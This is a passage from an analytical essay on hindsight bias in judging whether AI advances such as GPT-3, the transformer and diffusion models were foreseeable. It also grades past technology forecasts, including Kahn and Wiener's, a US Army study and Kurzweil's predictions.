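Mandel argued in *The Non-Obvious Problem* that the legal standard is also indeterminate, partly because it doesn't specify how large a step an invention must take or how much skill an ordinary practitioner has. People who call an AI method "foreseeable" often leave out the same information. A development may have been foreseeable to the few dozen specialists working on a problem but not to the average AI researcher, let alone to someone who had seen only a graph of computing prices.

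Obviousness in the legal sense is also an easier test to meet than foreseeability. A solution is obvious if a skilled person who had the problem would have thought of it. A forecaster must also predict that it will beat the alternatives, and many obvious ideas fail.

### From disappointing to obvious

Gwern describes a shift in opinion about GPT-3 that looks like field-wide hindsight bias. He recalls a disappointed reception in May 2020. Within half a year, after months of impressive samples and a best paper award, researchers were hurrying to say that they had predicted the result all along, since anyone could get it by extrapolating. By 2022, he writes, people thought it "boringly obvious" that larger models would give better results and dismissed such work as engineering.

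Reactions from 2020 support part of this. Gwern cites a post from the time titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". But by July, when outsiders had begun to use the model, opinion was divided. The philosopher David Chalmers called it one of the most interesting and important AI systems ever produced, while Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said there was far too much hype. In August, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus and the computer scientist Ernest Davis argued in *MIT Technology Review* that GPT-3 did not understand what it was writing. A handful of reactions can't establish what most researchers thought, but they show that people still disagreed strongly about the model after seeing what it could do.

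Some of the change was ordinary learning from new evidence. Someone who was disappointed in May and impressed in July had seen later samples, which showed abilities that the standard tests in the paper had measured poorly. By 2022, several larger models had given people further reason to expect scaling to keep working.

The claim to have predicted GPT-3 is different, because it concerns what people thought before they had this evidence. Saying that the result followed from extrapolation is at most half right. The scaling laws that OpenAI published in January 2020 let researchers estimate how well a larger model would predict text, but not which abilities would come with better prediction. Much of the excitement was about one such ability, learning new tasks from a few examples.

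Gwern's account is also a recollection, written two years later, when his side of the argument was winning. He may remember the early reaction as more negative than it was, which would make his own position look better. A proper test would take a list of researchers and compare what each wrote about very large models before May 2020 with what each later claimed to have expected.

### When a changed judgement is justified

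An outcome is evidence, so changing one's mind after learning it is often right. Fischhoff and Beyth give the example of an urn that contains red and blue balls in unknown proportions. Someone draws four balls, putting each one back before the next draw, and gets two red and two blue. The probability that the fifth ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the probability of blue on the next draw rises above 50%, because blue balls now seem more common. If every mixture was equally likely at the start, that probability rises to 4/7, or about 57%.

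The figure of 57% is correct for the next draw, but a person who had seen only the first four draws should still have said 50%. Roese and Vohs similarly think people should use what they learn from an outcome in present and future decisions, but not in judging someone who could not have known it.

AI methods are harder to judge than the urn, because people disagree about how strongly the earlier evidence supported each method. The outcome can help settle that disagreement. For example, a historian might not know whether the evidence of 1995, properly understood, justified a probability of 60% for neural networks or only 10%. If she considers both figures equally plausible, her average is 35%. The success of neural networks is six times as likely if 60% is right, so learning that they succeeded should raise her probability for that figure to 6/7 and her average to about 53%.

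Someone looking back can legitimately update her probabilities on the outcome, but only once. If the old evidence already looks stronger to her because she knows which method won, her starting probabilities include the outcome, and she counts it a second time when she updates them. Most people who look back at the history of AI can't tell how much they have done this.

Someone judging whether a method was foreseeable can reduce hindsight bias by looking up when each of her reasons first became available and dropping any that rest on later results. She can also apply the same reasons to a method that did not succeed. The argument from cheap compute supported genetic programming about as well as it supported neural networks, so if she now finds it convincing only for neural networks, knowing the outcome has probably made it seem stronger to her.

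New cases provide a stricter check. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* (Groß and colleagues, 2023) reports experiments in which people estimated values for a set of objects and then learned the true values of some. They later remembered their old estimates as closer to the truth than they had been, even when they had learned only the values of other objects of the same type. Their estimates for new objects also improved, so some hindsight bias seems to be a side effect of real learning. People who have learned from the success of neural networks which methods benefit most from compute should be able to predict later methods better than others can. If they can't, they have probably gained little more than a good explanation of the past.

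### Remedies

*Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's review of the work that followed his first paper, concludes that warning people about hindsight bias has no discernible effect. Warnings do occasionally help. *Should Obviousness in Patent Cases be Bifurcated to Avoid Hindsight Bias?* (2006) describes studies of commercial lawsuits in which mock jurors became much less biased after a defence lawyer told them that the other side wanted them to judge with hindsight. The same approach failed when the question was whether an invention had been obvious.

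Asking people to explain how a different outcome could have happened works better. In 1988, Hal Arkes and colleagues tested this on physicians who had learned the correct diagnosis of a case. Those who first gave a reason why each competing diagnosis might have been right showed less hindsight bias than those who didn't, though they still showed some.

In a series of experiments, thinking of two ways events could have turned out differently reduced hindsight bias, while having to think of ten increased it. Ten alternatives are hard to think of, and people take the difficulty as a sign that no other outcome was likely. Roese and Vohs therefore recommend considering no more than two or three. A historian of AI could write out how genetic programming or Bayesian program synthesis might have come to lead the field, and what each would have needed. The exercise would make her less certain, but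 she still would not know how likely either outcome should have seemed beforehand.

Written records are a good check on false memories. In 2022 Gwern reread his old notes on research papers and was reminded that he used to be very interested in automated searches for better network designs. He had seen them as a way to turn compute into better performance without relying on human experts. Simply enlarging a standard design turned out to work much better. His general reasoning about compute was sound but still led him to a poor method, which someone without notes could easily forget.

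Records may do less to preserve people's sense of surprise. Rubin's *Preregistration and the Hindsight Bias* describes a 2026 study in which Hartmut Blank and colleagues asked 351 researchers presenting posters at conferences how expected their results seemed afterwards. If preregistration protects against hindsight bias, researchers who had preregistered their studies should have found their results less expected, but the two were almost uncorrelated (−0.01). Blank and colleagues concluded that psychologists had overestimated how general the bias is. However, participants had chosen whether to preregister, so the two groups may have differed in other ways. A record still lets other people check what its author predicted, even if it doesn't change how expected the result feels to the author.

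The most reliable remedy is to ask people who don't know the outcome, because hindsight bias can't affect them. The experiments use such people for comparison for the same reason. Some lawyers have considered dividing patent trials so that the people deciding whether an invention was obvious don't yet know what it is. Grading old technology forecasts presents a similar problem, since a grader who knows what happened can read a vague prediction generously.

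For famous AI methods, it is almost impossible to find qualified judges who don't know the outcome. Anyone who knows enough to decide whether the transformer was foreseeable from the research of 2016 also knows about the transformer. Removing names and dates from the old papers would not help much, because an expert would recognise them. The nearest substitute is a language model whose training text ends before the method appeared, provided that the text contains no later information.

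## The transformer and diffusion models as they looked beforehand

People who already know which method won can still limit themselves to papers from before a chosen date and read about its rivals as carefully as they read about the winner. For the transformer, a suitable date is the end of 2016, about six months before its inventors published it. For diffusion models, it is the end of 2019, six months before the paper that made them competitive.

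### The parts of the transformer

In 2016 the leading translation programs were recurrent networks, which keep a running summary of what they read. The simplest kind squeezed the whole sentence into a fixed-size summary and wrote the translation from that. Kaiser and Bengio (2016) explain in *Can Active Memory Replace Attention?* that its translations got worse as sentences got longer. In 2014 Dzmitry Bahdanau, Kyunghyun Cho and Yoshua Bengio had introduced attention as a remedy, letting the network draw on every word of the original for each new word of the translation. By 2016 the best systems normally used attention, but nearly always as an addition to a recurrent network.

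One group at Google had already tried doing without the recurrent network. In *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference*, Parikh, Täckström and colleagues (2016) described a program that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The program used attention to match each word with the most relevant words in the other sentence, compared the matches and added up the results. It answered 86.3% of the test correctly, equalling the best earlier result, which came from a recurrent network with about nine times as many weights. When the program also used attention between words in the same sentence, the score rose to 86.8%.

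The program almost entirely ignored word order, so it made mistakes such as accepting that "Horses ride in a carriage pulled by a dog" followed from a sentence in which the horses do the pulling. Parikh and colleagues claimed only that comparing pairs of words mattered more than summarising whole sentences "at least for this task". One of them, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrent networks with attention in translation.

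Residual connections had also been available since 2015, and layer normalisation, which keeps the signals in a deep network at a steady size, since 2016. In *Attention Is All You Need*, Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) combined these with attention and added some refinements of their own. One was to scale down the attention scores, each of which is a sum of 64 products. If the numbers being multiplied are independent and typically about 1 in size, the sum is typically about √64 = 8. Scores that large can put nearly all the weight on one word and leave almost no gradient to learn from, so the transformer divides each score by 8.

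Another refinement was to run eight attention calculations, or *heads*, side by side in each layer. Kaiser and Bengio had described the problem this solves in October 2016. Attention tends to focus on a single item, which makes it hard to add 1250 and 2315 digit by digit, because each step uses two digits at once. They noted that two heads would make it possible, but recommended replacing attention with something else. Eight months later Łukasz Kaiser, who knew the components as well as anyone, was one of the transformer's eight authors.

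### A sequence of 1,000 words

*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains that a recurrent network must summarize the first two words of a passage before it can summarize the first three, so training time grows with the length of the passage however many processors are available. The slopes for gradient descent must also be calculated one step at a time, in reverse order, and working in sequence like this leaves most of a graphics chip idle.

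Vaswani and colleagues give formulas for the amount of computation in one layer of each kind of network. The table applies them to a passage of 1,000 words, with 512 numbers representing each word, as in their smaller model. The formulas leave out constant factors, so the figures are rough.

| Type of layer | Steps that must happen in order | Multiplications | Longest path between two words |
|---|---|---|---|
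| Recurrent | 1,000 | 262 million | 1,000 steps |
| Convolution, three words wide | 1 | 786 million | About 7 layers, if later layers skip over words |
| Attention | 1 | 512 million | 1 step |

A *convolution* combines each word with its neighbours, using the same weights at every position, so a chip can process all positions at once. The last column matters because a connection between two words is harder for a network to learn when the signal has to pass through many steps.

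Attention needs about twice as much arithmetic here as the recurrent layer, but it can finish much sooner. Suppose a chip can do the work of 1,000 recurrent steps in one clock tick. The attention layer then takes two ticks, while the recurrent layer still takes 1,000 because each step needs the result of the one before.

That advantage disappears if the chip has enough passages to process at once. It could process 1,000 passages together, taking the first word of each, then the second word of each, and so on. The recurrent layer would then use the whole chip and finish all the passages in 1,000 ticks, while attention would need about 2,000. With long passages, the chip usually doesn't have enough memory to do this, since it has to hold all of them at once.

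Bradbury, Merity and colleagues (2016), in *Quasi-Recurrent Neural Networks*, measured the same effect with a design that moved most of the computation out of the chain. One of their layers was 16.9 times as fast as a standard recurrent layer on 8 passages of 512 words, but only 1.3 times as fast on 256 such passages. The pressure from hardware was therefore strongest for long texts and milder for translation, where sentences are short and a chip can hold many of them. Vaswani and colleagues trained on batches of about 25,000 word pieces, enough for 1,000 sentences of 25 pieces each.

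### Rivals on the same evidence

By the end of 2016, several groups had noticed the idle chips and proposed different remedies. In *Neural Machine Translation in Linear Time*, Kalchbrenner, Espeholt and colleagues (2016) presented ByteNet, a DeepMind translation system built from convolutions. They started by requiring that the calculations run in parallel, that the path between any two words be short, and that the representation of a sentence grow with its length. These requirements would equally have supported using attention, which Vaswani and colleagues later justified partly by its parallel processing and short paths.

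The two teams disagreed about whether attention required too much computation. Kalchbrenner and colleagues also wanted running time to grow only in proportion to the length of the text, and they criticized existing systems for failing to do this. Doubling the length quadruples the comparisons that attention makes. Vaswani and colleagues replied that attention takes less computation than a recurrent layer when a sentence has fewer words than the representation of each word has numbers, which was usually true in translation. Someone in 2016 who expected compute to keep getting cheaper had some reason to worry less about the extra comparisons, but could not have told from the price trend how long future passages would be.

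ByteNet's results were good. A revised version from early 2017, which worked letter by letter, scored 23.75 BLEU on a standard English–German translation test. BLEU measures how closely a translation matches human ones, on a scale from 0 to 100. Google's recurrent system scored 22.62 working letter by letter and 24.61 working with pieces of words.

Kaiser and Bengio proposed a different candidate, *active memory*. Their network used convolutions to update its entire memory at every step, instead of using attention to select a few items to read. In their published results on English–French translation, it scored 29.6, compared with 26.4 for a recurrent network with attention and slightly more weights. The comparison favoured their method somewhat, because they let it try every plausible length for the translation and keep the best, and they acknowledged that larger attention models had done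 better. Other researchers were working on networks that read from and wrote to a separate memory, such as the Neural Turing Machine, which had learned simple algorithms.

The mildest remedy was to keep recurrence and make it cheap. In the design by Bradbury and colleagues, convolutions do the heavy calculations for all words at once, and only a weighted average runs in order:

*h*ₜ = *f*ₜ × *h*ₜ₋₁ + (1 − *f*ₜ) × *z*ₜ.

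Here *h*ₜ is the running summary after word *t*, *z*ₜ is the new information, and *f*ₜ, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old summary to keep. The multiplications are so simple that the chain takes hardly any time. The network scored 91.4% at classifying film reviews as positive or negative, compared with 90.9% for a standard recurrent network, and trained 3.2 times as fast.

### What the chips implied about the winner

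Convolutions, active memory and recurrence that took little compute all reduced the amount of computation that had to be done in sequence. Vaswani and colleagues made this point about several of these methods when they explained their own aims. A forecaster at the end of 2016 who knew how graphics chips worked could reasonably have predicted that the next leading translation system would do much less of its training in sequence. The prediction would have been useful because the best systems were still recurrent, and it came true within months.

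A forecaster would have had little reason to pick attention alone, because convolutional networks had better published scores. In May 2017, an ensemble of convolutional networks from Facebook held the highest scores on both standard translation tests. The transformer appeared in June, and its larger version scored 28.4 BLEU on English–German, two points more than any earlier system, using less than a third of the Facebook ensemble's training compute.

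Even after the transformer had succeeded, the trend didn't settle whether attention should work alone. *Is Attention All What You Need?* (2019) reports that attention combined with active memory reliably did better than either by itself. But attention has been hard to remove altogether. In 2022 Gwern was interested in simpler networks without it that were catching up, and in 2025 he added a note that they had remained distinctly inferior and that nobody used them in practice. Both findings would also be consistent with a mixture of attention and convolution becoming the leading architecture, and a forecaster in 2016 could have given that outcome at least as much probability as the one that occurred.

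Even the prediction about sequential work holds only for training. A transformer can process all the words together then because the correct translation is already known and a mask can hide the later words from the earlier ones. When it writes a new text, it still produces one word at a time. Vaswani and colleagues listed making this process less sequential as a goal for later research. In 2016, someone could have used the same hardware argument to predict that language programs would soon write whole paragraphs in a single step, and they would have been wrong.

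The use of transformers beyond language was even harder to foresee. Kaiser and Bengio thought active memory was the better choice for images, where convolutions already had the best results. The amount of computation required also made transformers look unsuited to images. A picture of 256 by 256 pixels has 65,536 pixels, so comparing each with every other takes about 4.3 billion comparisons. Researchers later reduced this number by cutting pictures into patches. With patches of 16 by 16 pixels, there are only 256 items and about 65,000 comparisons. This was a simple change to the system's design, which a graph of computing power would not have shown.

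### What the transformer's authors expected

The transformer's inventors expected it to be useful for more than translation. *Attention Is All You Need* ends with plans to apply it to images, audio and video, and two months later Uszkoreit (2017), in *Transformer*, wrote that they had already begun with images and video. He wrote that the design suited modern hardware much better, making training up to ten times as fast. They also tested it on parsing, which means working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. With little adjustment it scored 92.7, close to the 93.3 of the best specialised program.

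In 2024, NVIDIA brought seven of the transformer paper's authors together on stage. According to NVIDIA, one of them, Aidan Gomez, recalled that the ambition to handle every kind of data was there "on day zero". Such memories are suspect, especially when they come from people who have since founded companies based on the invention. But the documents from 2017 support him on the ambition, and the title of an early design document for the project already included "various tasks". Still, a plan to try the transformer on images is much weaker than a forecast that it will displace the methods already used for them. None of the published plans gives a probability or specifies what the transformer would replace.

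The transformer team needed its own experiments to be convinced that the model would work well for translation. Uszkoreit later recalled that the first versions were about as good as the best alternatives to recurrent networks, but no better than recurrent networks until Noam Shazeer joined the project and wrote his own version of the code. A colleague told Llion Jones, another member of the team, that he wasn't sure the project would work. Jones said in 2024 that when the team began removing parts of the model to see how much worse it would get, they were surprised to find that it improved. Someone with a complete description of the idea and access to the early results would still have had good reason to be unsure that it would work.

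Some details of the transformer's design were not essential. Using one attention head instead of eight lowered the score on the team's development test by 0.9 points. Replacing the sine waves that marked each word's position with positions learned in training gave nearly identical results. A forecaster who missed such details would have missed very little of practical value, so it would be harsh to judge a forecast against the exact published design.

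### Diffusion models before 2020

At the end of 2019, *generative adversarial networks* (GANs), which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues had introduced in 2014, made the most convincing artificial pictures. A GAN consists of two networks trained against each other. One turns random numbers into pictures, and the other is trained to distinguish these from real photographs. The two networks are difficult to keep in balance, and the first sometimes learns to make only a few kinds of picture. But once trained, it produces a picture in a single pass, and by 2019 the best GANs could generate faces that many people mistook for photographs.

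Diffusion models began in 2015, a year after GANs, when Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and three colleagues borrowed an idea from the physics of systems that drift towards disorder, such as ink spreading through water until it is evenly mixed. They added random noise to pictures in steps until only noise was left, and trained a network to reverse each step, which it could learn to do because the steps were small. Repeating the reversal many times turned random noise into a picture. The method worked on small images, but the results could not compete with those of GANs, which improved rapidly over the next few years.

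In 2019 Yang Song and Stefano Ermon reached a similar procedure by a different route. They trained a network to estimate the *score*, which says how to change each pixel of a noisy picture to make the whole more probable. Estimating the score is the same task as estimating noise. If a noisy picture is *x* + *σε*, where *x* is the original, *ε* is random noise and *σ* sets its strength, then

score = −(average *ε*, given the noisy picture) / *σ*.

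A network that can estimate the noise therefore also gives the direction to move in. Song and Ermon started from noise and took many small steps in that direction, reducing *σ* as they went. Their pictures were comparable to those of GANs, but only at small sizes.

In June 2020 Jonathan Ho, Ajay Jain and Pieter Abbeel joined the two lines of work. They simplified training so that the network only had to predict the added noise, and their pictures rivalled those of good GANs. Within about a year researchers at OpenAI had diffusion models that beat the best GANs on a large and varied collection of photographs, and in 2022 the leading text-to-image programs used diffusion.

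### Explanations after the event

The basic diffusion method was five years old by June 2020, and Song and Ermon had published promising results the year before, so Gwern exaggerated when he wrote in 2022 that diffusion had come "out of nowhere in June 2020". He was more justified in treating it as a surprise. He used it as his example of the "who ordered that?" shifts that he thought forecasters should expect without being able to name them, and he said in the same passage that nobody had even tried to explain its rise in hindsight.

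The published work does contain the material for an explanation. A diffusion model learns to predict noise, which is a fixed target, and has no competing network, so its training is steadier than a GAN's and easier to scale up. Training also runs well in parallel, because a program can add any amount of noise to a picture in a single calculation, which lets the network train on early and late stages together. The finished model refines a picture over many passes, so it can use more compute per picture, which matters less as compute gets cheaper.

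All of these reasons were available by the end of 2019, so the explanation doesn't depend on later results. But it fails the other check for hindsight, because the same reasons also applied to methods that did not win. Variational autoencoders, which compress a picture into a short code and learn to rebuild it, also avoided the contest between two networks and trained in parallel. So did normalising flows, which turn noise into pictures through a series of reversible steps. Programs that drew a picture one pixel at a time also had a fixed target, and used even more compute on each picture. A forecaster who found the explanation convincing in 2019 would have had reason to doubt GANs, but would have had at least four possible replacements to choose from.

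The hardware argument that had worked for the transformer was less useful for predicting diffusion models. The 2020 diffusion model needed 1,000 passes through the network, one after another, to make a single picture, while a GAN needed one. If a pass takes a fiftieth of a second, that is 20 seconds against 0.02. Someone who had learned from the transformer that the less sequential method wins would have ranked diffusion well below GANs. Applying the rule only to training, where transformers and diffusion models both work in parallel, would not have separated diffusion from GANs, which also train in parallel. Diffusion does need fewer steps than drawing pixel by pixel, since a colour picture of 256 by 256 pixels contains 196,608 separate values, but GANs were the strongest rival.

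### Scores at each level

Both cases can use the levels of specificity from the beginning, with the architecture level widened to include procedures such as diffusion.

| Level | Translation, from the end of 2016 | Pictures, from the end of 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Broad approach | Learning from examples, already in use | Learning from examples, already in use |
| Method family | Neural networks, already in the lead | Neural networks, already in the lead |
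| Type of architecture or procedure | Hardware favoured less recurrence, but not attention alone | Hardware gave no reason to prefer diffusion to GANs |
| One published design | Most parts in print, the combination untested | Basic method in print, the successful version untested |

At these dates a forecaster scores nothing on the upper two levels, because she only had to say that things would stay as they were. Her whole score depends on the lower levels. Suppose, using invented probabilities, that at the end of 2016 she considers three possibilities for the next leading translation system: ordinary recurrence, recurrence that needs less computation, and no recurrence. Each has a base rate of one third. Because she knows about the chips, she assigns 0.5 to no recurrence and gains log₂(0.5/0.333) ≈ 0.58 bits. She then divides that outcome among convolutions, active memory, attention alone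 and a mixture, each with a base rate of 0.25. Because of the published scores, she assigns only 0.2 to attention alone, which lowers her score by 0.32 bits. Her total is about 0.26 bits, less than if she had predicted only the direction of change.

For image generation, suppose she lists GANs, diffusion, variational autoencoders, flows and pixel-by-pixel methods at the end of 2019, with a base rate of 0.2 each. If she follows the record and gives GANs 0.6 and the others 0.1 each, she scores one bit worse than the base rate when diffusion wins. If she raises diffusion to 0.2 because of Song and Ermon's results, she matches the base rate. To score one bit better, she would have needed to give diffusion 0.4. She could have defended that only by judging the method itself more favourably than its record at the time supported, as Ho, Jain and Abbeel presumably did when they chose to work on it.

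## How past technology forecasts score when graded strictly

The transformer and diffusion models are only two cases, and people study them because they succeeded. Long lists of old forecasts give a broader picture because the forecasters could not go back and remove the failures. Researchers and bloggers have graded several such lists and found accuracy ranging from 3% to more than 75%, though a good part of that difference comes from the grading rules.

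### A hundred innovations for the year 2000

In 1967, Herman Kahn, a leading futurist, and Anthony Wiener published *The Year 2000*, which listed 100 technical innovations they considered very likely by the end of the century. For *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?* (Albright, 2002), eight experts rated each forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 ("What were they thinking?"). A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

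About 45% of the forecasts passed. The best included pervasive business use of computers and satellite broadcasts received directly at home. Among the worst were human hibernation and the use of nuclear explosives for mining. Albright found that about 80% of the forecasts about computers and communication were correct, while none of the other eight fields did better than 50%. He attributed this to computing already becoming steadily cheaper and more capable in 1967, which forecasters could see. The economist John Kay similarly argues that someone who in 1966 had projected the past pace of change in materials, transport and medicines would have expected far more than happened, and would have underestimated only electronics.

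Albright's explanation is plausible, but correct forecasts are also easier to make in a field that advances quickly. If engineers eventually build most of what people want from computers, almost any sensible prediction that computers will do something has a good chance of coming true. Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, points out that there is no poll of experts from the time to supply a base rate.

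Kahn and Wiener were also probably far too confident. They wrote that they would agree with 90 to 95% of the estimates that these innovations were very likely. They had a separate list of "less likely" developments, and their odds for those went as high as five to one, or 83%. Muehlhauser infers that they put each of the 100 above 83%, although they also wrote that the book was not an attempt to predict. Suppose they gave each innovation a probability of 0.9, and an observer gave each one 0.5. Their average score relative to the observer would be

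0.45 × log₂(0.9/0.5) + 0.55 × log₂(0.1/0.5) ≈ −0.90 bits per forecast.

The forecasts about computers and communication, 80% of which came true, would have scored about 0.2 bits better than the observer. Their confidence was roughly justified in this field, though it was far too high in most others.

### Military technology for 2020

Forecasters did much better in a US Army Research Laboratory study, *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018). It collected 81 forecasts, nearly all for 2020, from works written between 1991 and 2000, including a magazine article, a think-tank report and a novel. Ten senior Army scientists graded them, with four to ten grading each forecast, and could give partial credit. A forecast counted as right if a complete system anywhere in the world had passed its tests, was on sale, or was in use, even experimentally.

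The forecasts' average score was 0.76. Those about sensors, communications and electronic warfare averaged 0.87, and those about weapons, vehicles and protection 0.65. Albright found the same kind of gap.

Kott and Perconti contrast their result with a 2013 study by Fye and colleagues, in which only 14% of forecasts for eleven or more years ahead succeeded. The two studies used very different rules. Fye and colleagues required an event to happen within 30% of the forecast's length from the predicted year, so an event forecast in 1996 for 2020 had to happen between about 2013 and 2027. A technology that arrived in 2001 would therefore be a miss, although the Army rule would count it as a hit because it existed by 2020.

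The Army list also contained some forecasts that were easy to get right. One, published in 2000, was that computers would be widely used on the battlefield. Another was that an electromagnetic gun would operate on an aerial gunship, while a different author predicted that such guns would not be available on ground or air platforms, so one of the two was almost bound to be right. Kott and Perconti left out statements that were too vague to judge, and they did not count technologies that appeared but that no one on the list had predicted. They consider this second omission a profound limitation, since an army can suffer as badly from a weapon it failed to foresee as from a forecast that proved wrong.

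### Kurzweil's marks and other people's

Ray Kurzweil's forecasting record is among the most disputed. He counted 127 of his 147 forecasts (86%) as correct, including 12 that were "essentially correct" because they were off by only a year or two. He is not a neutral grader. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil's Slippery Futurism* notes that his businesses, one of which offered nine-day courses for $15,000, depended on the credibility of his vision.

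Armstrong (2013), in *Assessing Kurzweil*, asked volunteers to grade 172 statements about 2009 from Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999). Each volunteer received the statements in a different random order, so that those who stopped early would not all grade the same ones. A second group of volunteers, recruited through another website, graded more harshly. Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?* gives the results of a later project that graded his forecasts for 2019. The strictest grader was the programmer Dan Luu, who in *Futurist prediction methods and accuracy* (2022) went through the Wikipedia list of predictions that a supporter had cited as proof of the 86%.

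| Grader | Forecasts | What counted as right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil | 147 of his choice | Correct, or late by a year or two | 86% |
| Armstrong's nine volunteers | 172 for 2009 | True or weakly true | 42% |
| The second group of volunteers | The same set | True or weakly true | 30% |
| 34 volunteers in the later project | 105 for 2019 | True or weakly true | 24% |
| Luu | Wikipedia's list | True as written | 7% |

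The lists aren't the same, so grader leniency alone doesn't explain the gaps in the table. But the two groups of volunteers who graded the 2009 forecasts used the same scale, and their scores still differed by 12 points.

The same forecast can score 0, 50 or 100% depending on how it is graded. Kurzweil wrote that by 2009 intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. He meant highways with sensors that would guide the car while the driver relaxed. Armstrong's list has this forecast as two statements, and one volunteer marked the one about intelligent roads false and the one about local roads true, for a score of 50%. A grader who treats it as a single forecast would mark it wrong, because predicting that local roads would stay the same took no foresight. A generous grader could count motorways with traffic sensors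 and electronic signs as intelligent roads and mark both statements true.

### How a record gets inflated

Luu describes the most common trick, which is to make many predictions and count only the successes. Someone who gets 20 of 500 predictions right has an accuracy of 4%, but can still fill a page with impressive hits, and few people go back to look for the 480 misses.

Vague wording also makes forecasts look more accurate. Admirers of the designer Buckminster Fuller say he predicted Bitcoin, because he expected an accounting system that would measure wealth as energy, and Bitcoin takes energy to produce. Luu listened to the whole interview and found that Bitcoin does not come close to matching the system Fuller described. Forecasters can also move their dates. In 2001 Kurzweil expected that within ten years medicine would be adding more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy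 every year. By 2016, 15 years later, he had pushed the date back 18 years, to 2029.

A record can also look good because the forecasts were easy. The economist Bryan Caplan reports winning 23 out of 23 bets. According to Luu, he mostly waits for someone to make an unrealistic claim and then bets against it. This takes good judgement, but Luu notes that the approach can never predict a big change until it is already very likely. A forecaster can also predict one thing many times. A commenter on Armstrong's project described making a thousand predictions about computer performance in consecutive minutes, nearly all of which would come true or fail together.

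Another commenter suggested a good test for lenient marking. Some graders would get the original statements and others their opposites, such as "Technology X will not be ubiquitous". If the graders mark 60% of the originals and 60% of the opposites true, they tend to accept whichever version they get. No one appears to have tried this with Kurzweil's forecasts.

### The case for kinder marking

Holden Karnofsky, then one of the heads of Open Philanthropy, thinks the historical record is better than its reputation. For *The Track Record of Futurists Seems … Fine* (2022), he had Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin of Arb Research grade the nonfiction predictions of the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. He wanted forecasters who had thought seriously about developments somewhat like AI but had not become famous for being right. Leech (2022), in *Scoring the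 Big 3's predictive performance*, concludes that they "weren't great, but weren't terrible either". Karnofsky rated Kurzweil between "mediocre" and "fine", too aggressive overall but with some notable hits.

Luu objects that Karnofsky reached this verdict by adding "weakly true" to "true", when a forecast that is only weakly true is false as written. Counting only the "true" forecasts halves Kurzweil's score for 2019 from 24% to 12%. Both scores are hard to interpret without a base rate. Armstrong argued that even 30% was far better than chance, because these were specific claims and not yes-or-no questions. If a typical claim on the list had a 10% chance of coming true, a forecaster who got 30% right was making useful predictions, though he was still badly wrong to report 86%.

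Strict grading can also be unfair. It often counts one mistake many times. Volunteers unanimously marked five of Kurzweil's 2019 statements false, but all five were about virtual reality and failed for much the same reason. Strict grading can also drop the forecaster's stated uncertainty. Kott and Perconti turned "it is possible, if research succeeds" into a plain statement that the technology would exist, and partly for that reason they declined to compare individual authors. Finally, it can count a good description as a miss because the date is slightly off.

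Famous failed forecasts can become exaggerated, just as famous successes can. In a separate study of old AI forecasts, Muehlhauser (2016) looked up the originals. Writers often quote Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, as predicting in 1960 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years, but in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. Marvin Minsky, another founder, denied ever telling *Life* magazine in 1970 that a machine with average human intelligence was three to eight years away. The early optimism was real, though. Simon did predict in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years, and it took forty.

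People who grade forecasts also make mistakes. In 2012 Armstrong and Sotala reported that experts' predictions about AI were indistinguishable from non-experts'. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, traced this result to a spreadsheet error, and Armstrong and Sotala agreed.

### How often forecasters named a method

Most forecasts on these lists describe what a technology will do. Kott and Perconti note that a forecast can describe a component, a complete system, or a capability that some unspecified system will provide. Their list includes a sensor that recognises targets and a gun that finds its own target and fires. Neither forecast specifies how a computer would recognise a target, so people who believed in hand-written rules and people who believed in neural networks could have made the same forecasts and received the same marks.

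Kahn and Wiener's top-rated forecast was cheap, high-capacity communication around the world, "perhaps using satellites, lasers, and light pipes". They predicted the function and named the methods only as possibilities. Light pipes, now called optical fibres, turned out to carry most long-distance traffic, but the forecast would have been just as correct if satellites had done so.

According to Luu, the physicist and futurist Gerard O'Neill argued that people could safely have predicted the car before anyone had invented the internal combustion engine, because steam would also have worked. O'Neill applied the same reasoning to space travel and expected many space colonies by about 2010, but they were never built. The difficulty with this kind of forecast is knowing whether any of the possible methods will work well enough.

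None of these studies graded methods and functions separately, so they didn't measure which are predicted less accurately. A forecast that also names a method is more specific, so it should come true less often, but this difference is mostly not visible in published scores. Luu graded strictly but still gave credit when a forecast came true through a mechanism its author had not expected. For example, the business writer Patrick Dixon correctly predicted in 1998 that careful people would back up their data online. He reasoned that a backup would take thousands of floppy disks, although 100-megabyte disks were already common. Dixon scored 10%, and would have scored lower if his reasons had counted.

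Forecasters who named a method often chose the wrong one. In 1997 the physicist Michio Kaku expected chip makers to reach the limit of their usual method, printing circuits with ultraviolet light. He thought they would then turn to X-rays or electron beams, and later to computers made of light, molecules or DNA. He expected microprocessors to be obsolete by 2020. Chip makers kept improving ultraviolet printing instead, and microprocessors are still everywhere. Luu graded the forecasts in the half of Kaku's book that he read and marked 3% correct.

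Judging by the military list, a forecast can name a method and still score well. Forecasts about weapons for use against visible targets scored worst, at 0.50, and many of them named a mechanism, such as a laser or an electromagnetic gun. But forecasts about cyber and electronic warfare averaged 0.94, and several of those also named mechanisms, including microwave beams and electromagnetic pulses. Engineers already understood these in the 1990s, so the forecasters only had to predict that someone would build a working system from them.

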